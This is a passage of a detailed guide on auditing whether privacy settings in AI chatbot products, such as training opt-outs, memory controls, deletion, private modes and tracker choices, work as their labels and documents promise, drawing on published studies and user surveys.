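# Checking whether AI product settings do what they say

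## What the settings control and how they can fail

AI products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have settings (switches, menu choices and buttons) that let a user control what the product may record, keep, share, learn from or do. One is meant to keep a user's conversations out of the company's next model. Others delete a chat, clear an assistant's memory, or make it ask before it sends an email. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) counted 788 instances of such controls in the documentation of 30 AI products, which they reviewed in October 2026. Their count covers what companies document and doesn't establish whether the controls work, which a user can rarely tell by looking at the screen.

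Settings are hard to check largely because a single message ends up in many places, and a setting usually controls only one or two of them.

### The path of one message

Suppose someone opens a chatbot and asks why their left hand keeps going numb.

A user who types a question sends it deliberately, but speech may be sent by accident. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini can activate by mistake on a noise that resembles "Hey Google", and a recording may begin a few seconds before activation. The phone's microphone and location permissions limit what Gemini can collect from the device, but not completely. If a user turns off precise location for the Google app, Gemini may still receive it through Google Maps. Turning off the microphone also has no effect on words that have already left the device.

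On the web, a chatbot's page may send information to third-party trackers, which are pieces of code from other companies, embedded in a page or app, that report what users do there. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, traced how a health question reaches a tracker. Some chatbots put words from the question into the page's title, and chatbots typically give each conversation its own web address. Advertising and analytics tags collect titles and addresses by default. Session-replay tools, which record a page as the user sees it, can capture the full question and answer. On 17 of the 20 chatbots in the study, at least one outside company received some information. The controls that apply to these trackers are cookie choices, advertising opt-outs and the browser's own tracking protection. Telling the chatbot company not to train on the conversation does not affect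 a copy that a tracker has already sent elsewhere.

The question then reaches the provider's servers, where software combines it with the earlier turns of the chat and the provider's own instructions before the model writes a reply. Retention is how long the provider keeps data on its own systems, regardless of what the user's screen shows. Some products let the user choose a period, as Google does with automatic deletion after 3, 18 or 36 months. Many also offer a private mode, a temporary or incognito chat that the provider promises not to save, remember or use for training. Even so, OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, and Google keeps its temporary chats for 72 hours. OpenAI's version can also use what ChatGPT already remembers about the user, unless the user picks "Unpersonalized" before the first message.

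An ordinary chat also goes into the chat history, the list of past conversations on the user's screen. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's view at once, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already removed the chat's link to the account or must keep the chat for security or legal reasons. If the user had attached a photograph of the hand and ChatGPT had saved it to the file library, deleting the chat would not delete the photograph.

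Memory is information about a user that an assistant carries from one conversation to later ones. In *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) class it as derived data because the model writes it from what the user said. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from the chat history. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat therefore does not necessarily delete the memory. Deleting the memory also leaves the chat in place. The "Don't mention this again" button reduces later references to a fact without deleting its source. The visible memory is the part that the product shows the user on a settings page, and OpenAI acknowledges that its summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use.

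A provider's staff or contractors may also read users' conversations, a practice called human review. OpenAI says it does this to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support and troubleshooting, handle legal matters, and improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these reasons. Google keeps chats that reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity, because it has already disconnected those chats from the account. Kochar and colleagues found a documented way to opt out of human review in only 6 of the 30 products they examined.

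With a training opt-out, the company promises not to add a user's conversations to the text it uses to train new models. The opt-out matters because all six US developers whose policies were examined in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) used chats for training unless the user objected. The promise in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* covers new conversations, while the one in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* also covers earlier ones. Neither opt-out controls memory. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes memory and training as "separate settings", and OpenAI has further controls for voice and for Codex, its coding agent.

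Training alters a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its output. A chat used in training has no separate entry in the weights that someone could erase, because its influence is spread over numbers that also encode everything else the model learned. Anthropic says that opting out or deleting a chat does not remove it from training runs already in progress or from finished models. To remove it, a company would have to retrain the model without it or use "unlearning", a family of methods for adjusting the weights so that the text's influence disappears. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, describe reliable removal as an open problem.

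Deleted data stays in backups the longest. Google says that complete deletion from its storage systems usually takes around two months after a user presses delete, and that encrypted backups can hold the data for up to six months.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or changing files, as well as answering questions. If asked to find a neurologist, it might also fill in a clinic's booking form. A permission is a setting that controls which data an agent may read, which actions it may take, and whether it must ask first. Google's options range from "Don't allow" to "Always allow". These settings restrict the agent but not the clinic. OpenAI warns of the same limit in private mode, where a custom chatbot may send data to an outside service that keeps it for longer than 30 days under its own policy.

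Companies group these controls differently, so labels are a poor guide to what a setting does. Google's "Keep activity" switch affects chat history, training, human review for product improvement and access to some connected apps. OpenAI spreads comparable choices over several menus, so two people who have each turned off a data setting may have changed different things.

### Five kinds of mismatch

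A system may fail to do what a setting says for any of five reasons, each of which calls for different evidence and a different remedy. The examples in italics are invented.

The provider's statement may simply be false. *A company tells users that it erases voice clips after transcribing them, though its engineers never built a deletion step.*

The control may be real but broken by a fault. For example, an app update could switch training back on for everyone who had turned it off on a phone, and the company might not notice for two months. Companies acknowledge that such faults can happen. Google lists bugs, outages and failures in its protocols among the things that may delay a deletion.

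A setting may work as designed and still do less than its label suggests. For example, a button marked "Delete my health data" might clear the health page but leave on the server all the chats that the page's entries came from. The user and the company interpret this label differently, and a technical test alone is not enough to decide whose interpretation should count.

A stated exception may override the setting. *A company promises to delete private chats at midnight except those that its abuse filter flags, and the filter flags a nurse's question about overdoses.* Real products often have such exceptions. If a user has opted out of training at OpenAI, clicking thumbs-down on an answer may still release the entire conversation for training. When Google's "Keep activity" is off, sending feedback gives the company the last 24 hours of chats. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as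 breaking its rules, the company keeps the chat for up to two years and the scores those systems assign for up to seven.

Last, after the user chooses a setting, the company or a court may change what it does. For example, a diary app could promise never to train on entries, then be bought by a larger firm whose terms allow training from the following month. A 2025 court order in The New York Times' lawsuit made OpenAI keep consumer chats that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), that duty ended on 26 September 2025, but in October the company was still storing some data from April to September. A company can also openly change its terms for only part of its service. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for its Mythos-class models on every platform from 9 June 2026 but left its consumer plans unchanged.

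A false statement about a setting and a fault in the setting can look identical from outside, because in both cases the tester turns the switch off and the data still flows. Telling them apart requires evidence of what people at the company knew and when, which is in internal messages and bug reports. Testers can often find narrow effects and exceptions by reading the company's disclosures carefully before they begin, and those who skip this step may report disclosed behavior as a malfunction. Settings can also change later, so a result shows only how a setting worked when it was tested.

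### What an outsider can check

The stops on the path also differ in how much outsiders can learn about them. Some behaviour is observable, meaning a tester can record it directly. Some is inferable, meaning it shows only in how the product later behaves, and the rest is hidden.

| Stop | Typical setting | What an outsider has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Device and web page | Microphone and location permissions, cookie choices | Observable: traffic leaving the device |
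| Chat history | Delete button | Observable on screen; the server's copy is hidden |
| Memory | Memory switch, "forget" commands | Inferable from later answers |
| Server logs and backups | Private mode, automatic deletion | Hidden |
| Human review | Opt-out, where one exists | Hidden |
| Training data and weights | Training opt-out | Hidden, with possible traces in a later model |
| Agent's actions | Permissions | Partly observable: sent emails, changed files |

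Testers can start with network traffic, since their own browser sends it. Jazlan and colleagues recorded the requests that left Chrome during a chat, decoded them, and searched them for the question, the account holder's name and email address, and scrambled versions of these. A match is strong evidence that the data was sent, but a search with no matches can miss data sharing, because analytics data can leave through the chatbot's own web address, where it does not stand out as traffic to an outside company. On ChatGPT, they saw requests to chatgpt.com that contained fields related to Datadog, another company's monitoring service. A company can also forward data from its own servers, which a browser would not show.

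Testing memory takes longer, because the tester has to mention a fact in one conversation and ask about it in another. The model must not be able to guess the fact, so testers usually plant a canary, an invented, improbable piece of text whose later appearance shows that the system kept or learned it. Jarin and colleagues built fictional people out of such details to test five assistants. They could not rely on the settings page, because a product may hold memories that it does not display. Here too, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one, since a product that stops mentioning the canary may still have it stored. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) showed how far forgetting something can differ from not mentioning it, using a version of Google's Gemma 3 model with a purpose-built memory. After Ramesh excluded a conversation's entries from that memory, an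 attack could still distinguish it from a memory that had never held them.

Retention and training settings are the hardest to check. The screen looks the same whether the provider erases a deleted chat after 30 days or never. Testers can check for training indirectly, either by planting canaries in chats and looking for them in a later model, or by using membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Both methods may reveal that a company trained on text it had promised not to use, but a negative result can't prove that it didn't, since a model can learn from a text without showing any detectable sign of it.

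Beyond that point, the evidence has to come from inside: a regulator's inspection, documents that a court has ordered a company to hand over, or an auditor with access to the servers. Engineers have also tried to build some of the proof into the machines through remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware produces a signed report of which software it is running. An outsider can then compare the program on the server with one that experts have examined. The report identifies the program, but someone still has to establish that the program deletes what it should and that no copy of the message went to a machine the report doesn't cover.

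## Writing down what a setting promises

ChatGPT's training opt-out is a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone". No test could show that label to be false, because it mentions no data, date or exceptions. Anyone checking a setting therefore has to start by turning its label into testable statements, using whatever the company has published about it. This takes more patience than technical skill, since companies usually spread the details over several pages that don't always match.

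### Collecting the wording

At a minimum, testers should save the on-screen text around the switch, the help page that explains it and the privacy policy, all on the same day, and write the date on each copy. OpenAI's help pages give only the time since the last edit ("Updated: 1 hour ago"), so nobody can tell from an undated copy whether it came before or after a change. Google dates its pages but revises them often. Its Gemini privacy page was dated 19 May 2026, then Google revised it on 10 August, and Kochar and colleagues cite a version from 13 October.

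Three documents are often too few. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened new accounts to see what each company showed during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. They ended up with 28 documents for six companies, including six for OpenAI. In nearly every case, the secondary documents described uses of data that the main policy left out. Amazon's privacy policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers had to rely on a notice inside its chatbot, Nova. Several companies changed their policies during the study. According to King and colleagues, most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary ones.

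The screens also vary from user to user. Li and colleagues went through six chatbot platforms between 19 November 2024 and 2 January 2025, each as a signed-out visitor, a free user and a paying user. They took screenshots of every screen that offered control over data, including 95 screenshots on the first pass through ChatGPT. They discarded their early notes on what made ChatGPT store a memory because they couldn't verify what happens behind the interface by walking through it.

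What a setting does can also depend on the country. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the documents and screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek from 1 to 23 February 2026, but did not test the systems themselves. He found that turning off Gemini's "Keep activity" switch also disables some personalization, but only outside the European Economic Area and the UK. Anyone saving a screen should therefore note the plan, country and device.

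### Five questions

After gathering the documents, the tester asks what data the setting covers, which step in the message's handling it affects, when it takes effect, how long it applies, and what exceptions there are.

The word "opt-out" doesn't specify what a user can opt out of. In the policies that Li and colleagues compared, ChatGPT and Gemini let users opt out of training, Character.ai and Claude let them opt out of targeted advertising, and Pi let them opt out of third-party cookies. Recording whether the setting is on or off for a new account is also safer than writing "opt-in" or "opt-out", since people use these terms inconsistently. Companies often don't state this default. Kochar and colleagues found it stated for only 40% of the controls in their audit, and for 19% of the opt-outs that users have to request from the company.

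A company's documents may not answer every question about a setting. DeepSeek's policy gave users a right to opt out of training, but Christakis could not find a clear description of where the control was or what conditions applied. In such cases the tester should leave the entry blank, because filling it with a guess would mean testing a promise the company never made.

### One switch, worked through

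The ChatGPT switch is under Settings, then Data controls. The main promise is on a separate help page, where OpenAI says that after a user opts out, "new conversations will not be used to train our models".

The switch covers text chats, including archived ones. Voice and the extra material that Codex can draw from a programmer's working environment each have their own control. The switch affects only training. It applies to new conversations, and OpenAI gives no expiry date for the choice. The two stated exceptions are conversations in which the user rates an answer and sessions in Daybreak, one of OpenAI's "Trusted Access" programs for more sensitive work. These answers and a few details from the same pages produce eight statements.

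| Statement | What would prove it false |
|---|---|
| 1. On a new personal account on the Free, Plus or Pro plan, the switch is on until someone turns it off. | A new account on which it starts off |
| 2. OpenAI trains no model on text chats that a signed-in user starts after turning the switch off, apart from the exceptions in 6 and 7. | Such a chat in the training data, or clear traces of one in a later model |
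| 3. Turning the switch off on one device turns it off everywhere the user is signed in. | A second device on which it stays on |
| 4. Chats from before the change stay in the history. | A chat that disappears |
| 5. A temporary chat stays out of training even with the switch on, unless the user saves it. | An unsaved temporary chat in the training data |
| 6. Rating an answer releases the conversation around it and no other. | An unrated chat in the training data of a user who rated a different one |
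| 7. A Daybreak session releases only what happens in that session. | Chats from outside the session in the training data |
| 8. With the switch off, OpenAI does not train on the user's conversations with customer support. | A support conversation in the training data |

Anyone with two devices can check statements 1, 3 and 4 in a few minutes. The others concern OpenAI's servers, so checking them requires the slower methods for testing a training opt-out. Statement 8 is also only implied. OpenAI says it may use support conversations if training is on, but doesn't explicitly say that it won't if training is off. Testers should mark implied statements like this one, because a company can deny having made them.

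Writing the statements also exposes an ambiguity in "new conversations". OpenAI does not explain on either help page whether a message counts as new if a user turns the switch off and then adds the message to a chat from last year. A careful tester would avoid the problem by starting a fresh chat.

The last step is to note where the documents conflict. OpenAI describes the Daybreak exception on its data controls page but not on the page with the main promise. OpenAI's *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync*, a two-sentence answer, mentions no exceptions. In it, OpenAI promises not to use new conversations to "improve" its models, which is a broader word than "train" and could include work such as building safety filters. The data controls page and OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* both list Free, Plus and Pro as the plans on which training is on by default.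 Neither list includes Go, another consumer plan, although Christakis recorded training as on by default for Go in February. The documents also name different products. A copy of the main explainer that OpenAI updated on 13 March 2026 lists Sora and Operator alongside ChatGPT, while the help-page version lists ChatGPT and Codex.

Some of these differences probably exist only because OpenAI updated one page before another. A conflict at X, the social network that includes the chatbot Grok, is harder to explain that way. X offers a setting that stops training on a user's exchanges with Grok. But according to Christakis, X's terms of service from 15 January 2026 let the company use prompts and outputs "for any purpose", including training.

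When documents conflict, the tester can write a statement for each version and test the narrowest first. If the company has broken that one, it can't use its other documents to excuse the result.

### Exceptions that narrow a promise

**Feedback.** xAI, the company behind Grok, has a rule similar to OpenAI's, under which a rating releases the whole conversation. In February 2026, Christakis found xAI's rule on a help page but not on the screen where users opt out. Google's exception instead covers chats from a 24-hour period, including any uploaded files and material from connected apps in those chats. Rating a ChatGPT response could therefore release a conversation that has been running for months, while feedback on Gemini could release several unrelated chats from the same day.

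Tom's Guide compared six assistants and described the opt-outs for ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Grok as covering future conversations. Anthropic's own promise for Claude is broader and includes earlier chats. Christakis notes that if a Claude user resumed an old conversation after accepting Anthropic's 2025 terms, the current training setting applied to it.

Anthropic may use chats flagged by its automated filters to improve its internal safety models, even if the user has opted out of training. Tom's Guide points out that Anthropic's policy doesn't define what triggers a flag or commit the company to telling users when their chats are flagged. When "Keep activity" is off, Google still uses chats, with help from human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public. Under its May 2026 notice, Gemini's settings also don't control whether Google turns chats into anonymized data to improve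 its services. Yet Google promises in the same notice that it won't use future chats to improve its AI models if "Keep activity" is off and the user gives no feedback. A tester would have to ask Google whether that promise covers the anonymized data.

**Retention after deletion.** Google's three-year retention of reviewed chats makes deletion hard to test, because users usually can't find out whether a reviewer has seen a given chat. If a deleted chat turned up on Google's servers a year later, an outsider couldn't tell whether deletion had failed or the exception had applied. Li and colleagues found an even less predictable exception at Character.ai, where users create characters for others to talk to. The company reserved the right to keep a public character running after its creator had deleted their account, if the character had become popular enough.

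**Linked choices.** Some settings make users give up one thing to get another. With "Keep activity", for example, Gemini users can't opt out of training without giving up their chat history. This may be why King and colleagues classify Google inconsistently. They write that it offers no clear way to opt out of training, but their summary table lists one. ChatGPT users can turn off training and keep their history, which Christakis considers the better design.

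When Anthropic changed its consumer terms, it tied how long it keeps users' data to whether they allow training. Previously, it did not train on chats with Claude unless users agreed, for example by submitting feedback. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on chats from its Free, Pro and Max plans unless users turned off a new switch, "Help Improve Claude". Existing users saw the switch on a screen where they had to accept the new terms by 28 September, and new users see the choice when they sign up. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if the switch is on and for 30 days, as before, if it is off. The five-year period does not apply to conversations that users delete.

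Christakis counts this among the more visible opt-outs he studied, but he objects that someone deciding whether to help improve Claude may not realize they are also deciding how long Anthropic keeps their chats. The change also shows why it is better to record a switch's position than to call it "opt-in" or "opt-out". King and colleagues describe the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out in their main text and the reverse in a footnote, and Tom's Guide calls the new switch an opt-in.

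### Settings that companies do not offer

For some products, there is no promise to write down. Kochar and colleagues set out to audit 22 companies, 18 of which had a suitable publicly available product. They used an AI model to find privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation, then checked every page themselves. Deletion was the most widely offered control, documented for 27 of 30 products. Training opt-outs were documented for 18 of the 29 products to which one could apply. Users could set how long the company kept data in 16 of 30 products, and could opt out of analytics or product-improvement uses in only 7 of 29.

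The audit covered only documentation, so an opt-out counted even if it never worked. The researchers worked from the United States and may also have missed controls offered only in other countries, or described only behind a login or in a business contract. The number of products with a working training opt-out could therefore be lower or higher than 18.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Companies have a good answer to part of this criticism, because they do disclose the exceptions, sometimes on the same page as the promise, and some exceptions would be hard to give up. A provider that could never look at a flagged chat would struggle to investigate someone using its model to write malware. Google says it processes chats to detect fraud, fix failures, update its safety filters and answer legal demands, among other things, and that the law sometimes requires human review of feedback. Christakis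 explains that Anthropic's long retention of safety scores helps it notice when a filter starts to flag more or fewer chats. OpenAI says the Daybreak exception helps it strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. Ratings also need some context, since an engineer can't learn much from a thumbs-down without seeing the answer.

This defense works better for safety and legal exceptions than for feedback. An engineer could read a rated conversation to find out what went wrong without adding it to the training data, and the company could ask for permission first. Christakis recommends that ratings not override an opt-out, or that companies at least show an unavoidable notice first.

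Even when an exception is justified, the setting's label can still mislead. A disclosure on a separate page corrects the impression only for people who find that page, and King and colleagues call putting important facts outside the main policy "disorganized at best and misleading at worst". Even determined readers can get the exceptions wrong. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT*, an August 2026 guide to what the training switch leaves on, describes feedback as the only documented way for a complete chat to enter training after an opt-out. It omits the Daybreak exception, which OpenAI may have added later. The guide also says that support conversations work like ratings, but OpenAI says their use depends on the switch. Most users are unlikely to work out the exceptions from a label and a toggle if a journalist writing about them can misread them.

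Testers can write two sets of statements about what a setting does, one based on the full documents and one on what an ordinary user would take the label to mean. If the system contradicts the first set, the company has broken its own stated terms, whether through a fault or a false statement. If it satisfies the first set but contradicts the second, the setting works as documented and the complaint is about the label, which may still matter to a regulator. The second set needs evidence of how people read these labels, because testers who have studied the documentation no longer read them as ordinary users would.

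## What users think the settings do

Most users don't read the documents that explain a setting's limits. In *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 chatbot users in the UK, and 24% said they had read a chatbot's privacy policy. Most of the others have little besides the label to tell them what a setting does.

### Training opt-outs

Malki and colleagues used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. The invitation didn't mention privacy because that might have attracted people who already cared about it. Before the survey, 61 of the 211 participants (29%) knew that they could opt out of training, and 15 (7%) had done so. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), only two of the students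 interviewed mentioned opting out of training as a way to protect sensitive information before the study, and three mentioned temporary chats.

Malki and colleagues also tested whether people understood the opt-out. They showed participants a settings page for an invented chatbot, ConvoGenie, and asked what would happen if they turned off "Chat history and training". Just over half (54%) chose the correct answer, that the company would stop training on their data but its models would keep what they had already learned. Another 36% thought the models would also lose what they had learned, and 10% expected training to continue.

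The last group may have understood the promise but not believed it, rather than misread the screen. Such doubt is common. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), by Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, surveyed 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each participant read descriptions of four of nine controls, in wording drawn from real apps, then rated each control and explained the rating. In their explanations, 121 people (34%) doubted that the controls would work as promised, and 59 (17%) thought no control could really protect them.

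Of the nine controls, the training opt-out made participants feel the least protected. Its odds of getting a higher rating were about a quarter of those for a button that deletes a conversation. Some participants had not considered that a company might train on their chats until they read about the opt-out. Others were unsure whether "training" would affect only their own chatbot or everyone's.

Kwesi and colleagues probably understate the confusion. After each description, they asked a multiple-choice question about what the control did, and they excluded anyone who failed two or more. This is a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it also removes people who paid attention and still misunderstood.

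### Deletion

Participants in the UK survey were much better at predicting what they would see on the screen than what would happen on the company's servers. After pressing "Delete all chats", 90% expected to lose access to their chats immediately, which is what happens in most products. But 76% also expected permanent deletion to be immediate, and another 12% expected it within days, whereas OpenAI allows itself 30 days, not counting exceptions. When asked when a model would lose what it had learned from the chats, 43% said within days and 47% said never. The answers about deleting a whole account were similar.

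Some users don't use the delete button when they want to remove data. Some of the US women interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) assumed that typing "Delete" into the chat would remove their data. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 15 regular AI users a prototype assistant with conventional memory controls and asked them to deal with information they didn't want it to remember. Seven asked the assistant to forget, three found the memory page without help, and two deleted the conversation.

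One of the seven participants had asked the assistant to forget a phone number and then asked for the number back. The assistant replied that it didn't remember. The number was still visible further up the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it." This suspicion is reasonable, since Jarin and colleagues could still get some personal details out of ChatGPT after deleting everything they could.

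### Memory

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. They found four mental models, meaning the rough pictures people carry of how a system works:

- **Memory lasts for one conversation.** People who believed this started a new chat when they wanted to clear what the assistant knew.
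- **Memory is more training data.** On this view, the company adds users' chats to the material from which the model learns, and other people might see them.
- **Memory is a set of notes.** Some participants, often those with technical experience, thought the system summarized conversations and stored selected points separately. This is the closest to how ChatGPT's saved memories work.
- **No clear idea.** Many participants said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

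The first two beliefs could lead people to the wrong setting. Someone who thinks a new chat wipes the assistant's memory has no reason to look for a memory switch, and someone who thinks memory and training are the same thing might turn off training and expect the assistant to forget them. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many people held each belief. Some participants were used to older chatbots such as ChatGPT 3.5, and the belief that memory lasts for one conversation is accurate for a product with no memory feature.

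Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets* and found that most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them. Their expectations were evidently wrong, but surprise alone doesn't show which label or screen misled them. A tester would need to record what people expect before showing them what ChatGPT has stored about them.

Labels can also be too vague for users to predict what a setting will do. In August 2026, Anthropic added a setting that keeps sensitive topics out of Claude's memory. Its examples include health, religious beliefs and politics. When Xu and colleagues asked 146 people what they had wanted an AI to forget, the answers also included negative thoughts about themselves, conflicts with other people and career problems. Nobody seems to have tested whether Claude's users think "sensitive" covers those topics.

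### Consent and exceptions

Most exceptions in company policies depend on what the data is used for, but users may not think about their data that way. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues showed each of 300 US ChatGPT users 30 hypothetical cases in which someone obtained the user's chats. They varied seven details: the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, which chats were obtained, whether the user had consented, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether they still contained identifying information.

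Only consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying information detectably affected how appropriate people found the sharing. Whether a hospital or a technology company received the chats made no detectable difference, nor did whether the purpose was advertising or research. This somewhat supports Christakis's proposal that companies should not let a rating override an opt-out, because a user who clicks thumbs-down hasn't knowingly agreed to anything. But Tran and colleagues asked what people find acceptable, and a company can do something users dislike without misleading them about it.

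### Running a comprehension test

Few researchers have shown people a real, current setting and scored their predictions of what it does. Malki and colleagues used mock-ups, and Kwesi and colleagues used written descriptions. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) used a simulated ChatGPT to study whether people used the settings, but did not score their understanding of them. Someone assessing a particular product will therefore probably have to run their own test, which need not be expensive. Malki and colleagues paid each participant £1.25 for a five-to-ten-minute survey, so 200 participants would cost £250 plus the recruitment site's fees.

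The tester should show the screen exactly as it appears in the product, because even a helpful explanation can change the result. Malki and colleagues added a definition of model training after some people in their pilot didn't recognize the term, so their participants knew slightly more than someone who opens a settings page.

The questions should be about concrete outcomes, such as "Will ChatGPT still be able to use your dog's name next week?", so that they have right answers. Asking "Do you understand this setting?" measures confidence instead. The tester takes the right answers from the company's documents and drops any question they don't answer. Some questions should cover things the setting doesn't affect, because otherwise a participant who thinks it stops everything would get full marks.

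Each question also needs a "not sure" option and should ask what the setting is supposed to do. A separate question should ask whether the participant trusts the company to do it. Otherwise the tester will count skeptics as people who misread the screen.

Suppose a tester shows 200 ChatGPT users the "Improve the model for everyone" switch turned off and asks them five questions. The results below are invented.

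| Question | Documented answer | Wrong | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI train on an ordinary chat you start tomorrow? | No | 18 (9%) | 22 (11%) |
| Will last month's chats disappear from your history? | No | 26 (13%) | 14 (7%) |
| Can OpenAI's staff still read a chat to investigate abuse? | Yes | 84 (42%) | 44 (22%) |
| Can ChatGPT still use what it remembers about you? | Yes | 92 (46%) | 30 (15%) |
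| If you rate an answer, may OpenAI train on that conversation? | Yes | 124 (62%) | 36 (18%) |

The average error rate of 34% is of little use because nearly everyone understands the main promise, while most people get the exception for ratings wrong. The tester should report each question separately.

On the memory question, 92 of the 170 people who gave a definite answer were wrong, about as many as random guessing would produce, so they probably don't know. On ratings, 124 of 164 were wrong, which points to a shared false belief. That belief makes users feel safer than they are, the kind of error that matters most when judging whether a label misleads. The 124 people are 62% of all 200 participants, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 13 for a sample of 50.

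The same method works for the prompts AI agents use to ask for approval. It can't determine how many wrong answers make a label deceptive, because there is no agreed threshold. When users sued Google over one of its privacy switches, a jury had to judge what the users had agreed to.

### Limits of the evidence

None of these studies can show what share of chatbot users worldwide misunderstand a setting. More than 70% of the participants in the UK survey had a university-level education. Everyone in the evaluation by Xu and colleagues had previously wanted an AI not to remember something, and the interview studies are too small to support percentages.

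People's stated views on privacy also don't reliably predict what they do. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT. Low use of the training opt-out may reflect low concern rather than ignorance, since 74% of the UK participants were slightly concerned or not concerned at all about companies training on chats. Kwesi and colleagues, however, defend using stated preferences by citing an earlier meta-analysis that found no significant difference between people's privacy intentions and their behavior.

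Some people may leave settings unchanged because of where companies put them. In the simulated ChatGPT, none of the ten participants looked for the training or memory switches, which were in the profile menu, as they are in the real product. When the researchers added a panel showing both switches next to the chat, eight people explored them and five used at least one. A comprehension test can't detect this problem because it shows everyone the screen, so it should be paired with a task in which people have to find the setting themselves.

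The products have also changed since much of the fieldwork. ConvoGenie had one switch for both history and training, while ChatGPT now has separate controls. OpenAI also offers some users a choice between "improved" memory and the older saved memories. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, the newer system rewrites its own entries, for example changing a planned trip to Singapore to a past one after the date passes. Participants in the earlier interviews are unlikely to have had a view on this. Claude's memory also changed in August 2026 and now carries over between ordinary chats and Cowork, where Claude works on longer tasks.

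### The objection that confusion is inevitable

A company could reply that some users will misread any label. Training, memory and retention are complicated, a switch has room for only a few words, and most users don't read longer explanations. If a third of users would get a question about a setting wrong however the company worded the label, the difficulty of the subject explains the error rate better than the wording does.

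This is partly right, so a high error rate alone is weak evidence against a company. A tester can address this by trying different wording. In the invented example, the tester could show another 200 people the same switch with one added line: "If you rate an answer, we may train on that conversation." If the share who were wrong about ratings fell from 62% to 25%, the company could no longer call that confusion unavoidable. The new version would also have to fit on the screen and not create new mistakes, such as making people think that ratings affect memory.

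Published evidence for better designs doesn't yet meet this standard. Xu and colleagues built FENCE, a tool that lets users choose categories of information in advance and keeps conversations containing them out of memory. Twelve of their 15 participants rated its behavior easier to understand than that of conventional controls, but the researchers did not score participants' predictions of what it would do. In a study by Kwesi and colleagues, some participants took "local-only processing" for a speed feature or a way to continue a chat on another device. The researchers suggest replacing it with "Your conversations never leave your device", which sounds much clearer, but they haven't tested it.

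## Testing private modes and tracking choices

Private modes and cookie choices are easier to check than most settings, because a tester can record what the browser sends to third-party trackers with the setting on and off. But the recording can't show whether the provider kept the private chat on its own servers, for example under a court order.

Before recording anything, the tester needs to know what the company promised. Jazlan and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, found that the notices in private chats mainly cover retention, training and personalization, not tracking. If a private chat's title reached Google, the company might therefore have broken no written promise, though the user would probably be surprised. Companies do make a promise about trackers in cookie banners, but they decide which trackers count as "essential" and keep running after a user refuses.

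### Recording and searching the traffic

The tester opens a new account in a browser with no cookies or history, using a name and email address created only for the test. The choice of email provider may affect tracking. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026), a Stony Brook University study of 42 chatbots, reports that 24% of requests went to trackers when the account used a Gmail address and 19% when it used another provider. The researchers ran only one session per configuration, so the difference could be due to chance.

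The tester then chooses a prompt. Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into every chatbot, a sensitive query that also implies a location. Ordinary words can appear in web traffic for other reasons, so it helps to add something improbable, such as the name of an invented clinic. The tester also has to note the title the chatbot gives the conversation and search the traffic for that too.

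The network panel in a browser's developer tools can save each request with its address, headers, cookies and contents. Jazlan and colleagues used Chrome because, unlike Safari and Firefox, it had no built-in tracking protection to hide what the chatbots would otherwise send. Recording should start before the chatbot's page loads.

The tester decodes the traffic in the saved file before searching it for the prompt. Websites often compress or re-encode data before sending it, so a search of the undecoded file can miss the prompt. In Base64, a common encoding, "pregnancy" becomes "cHJlZ25hbmN5", and the encoded form can change if other text comes before the word.

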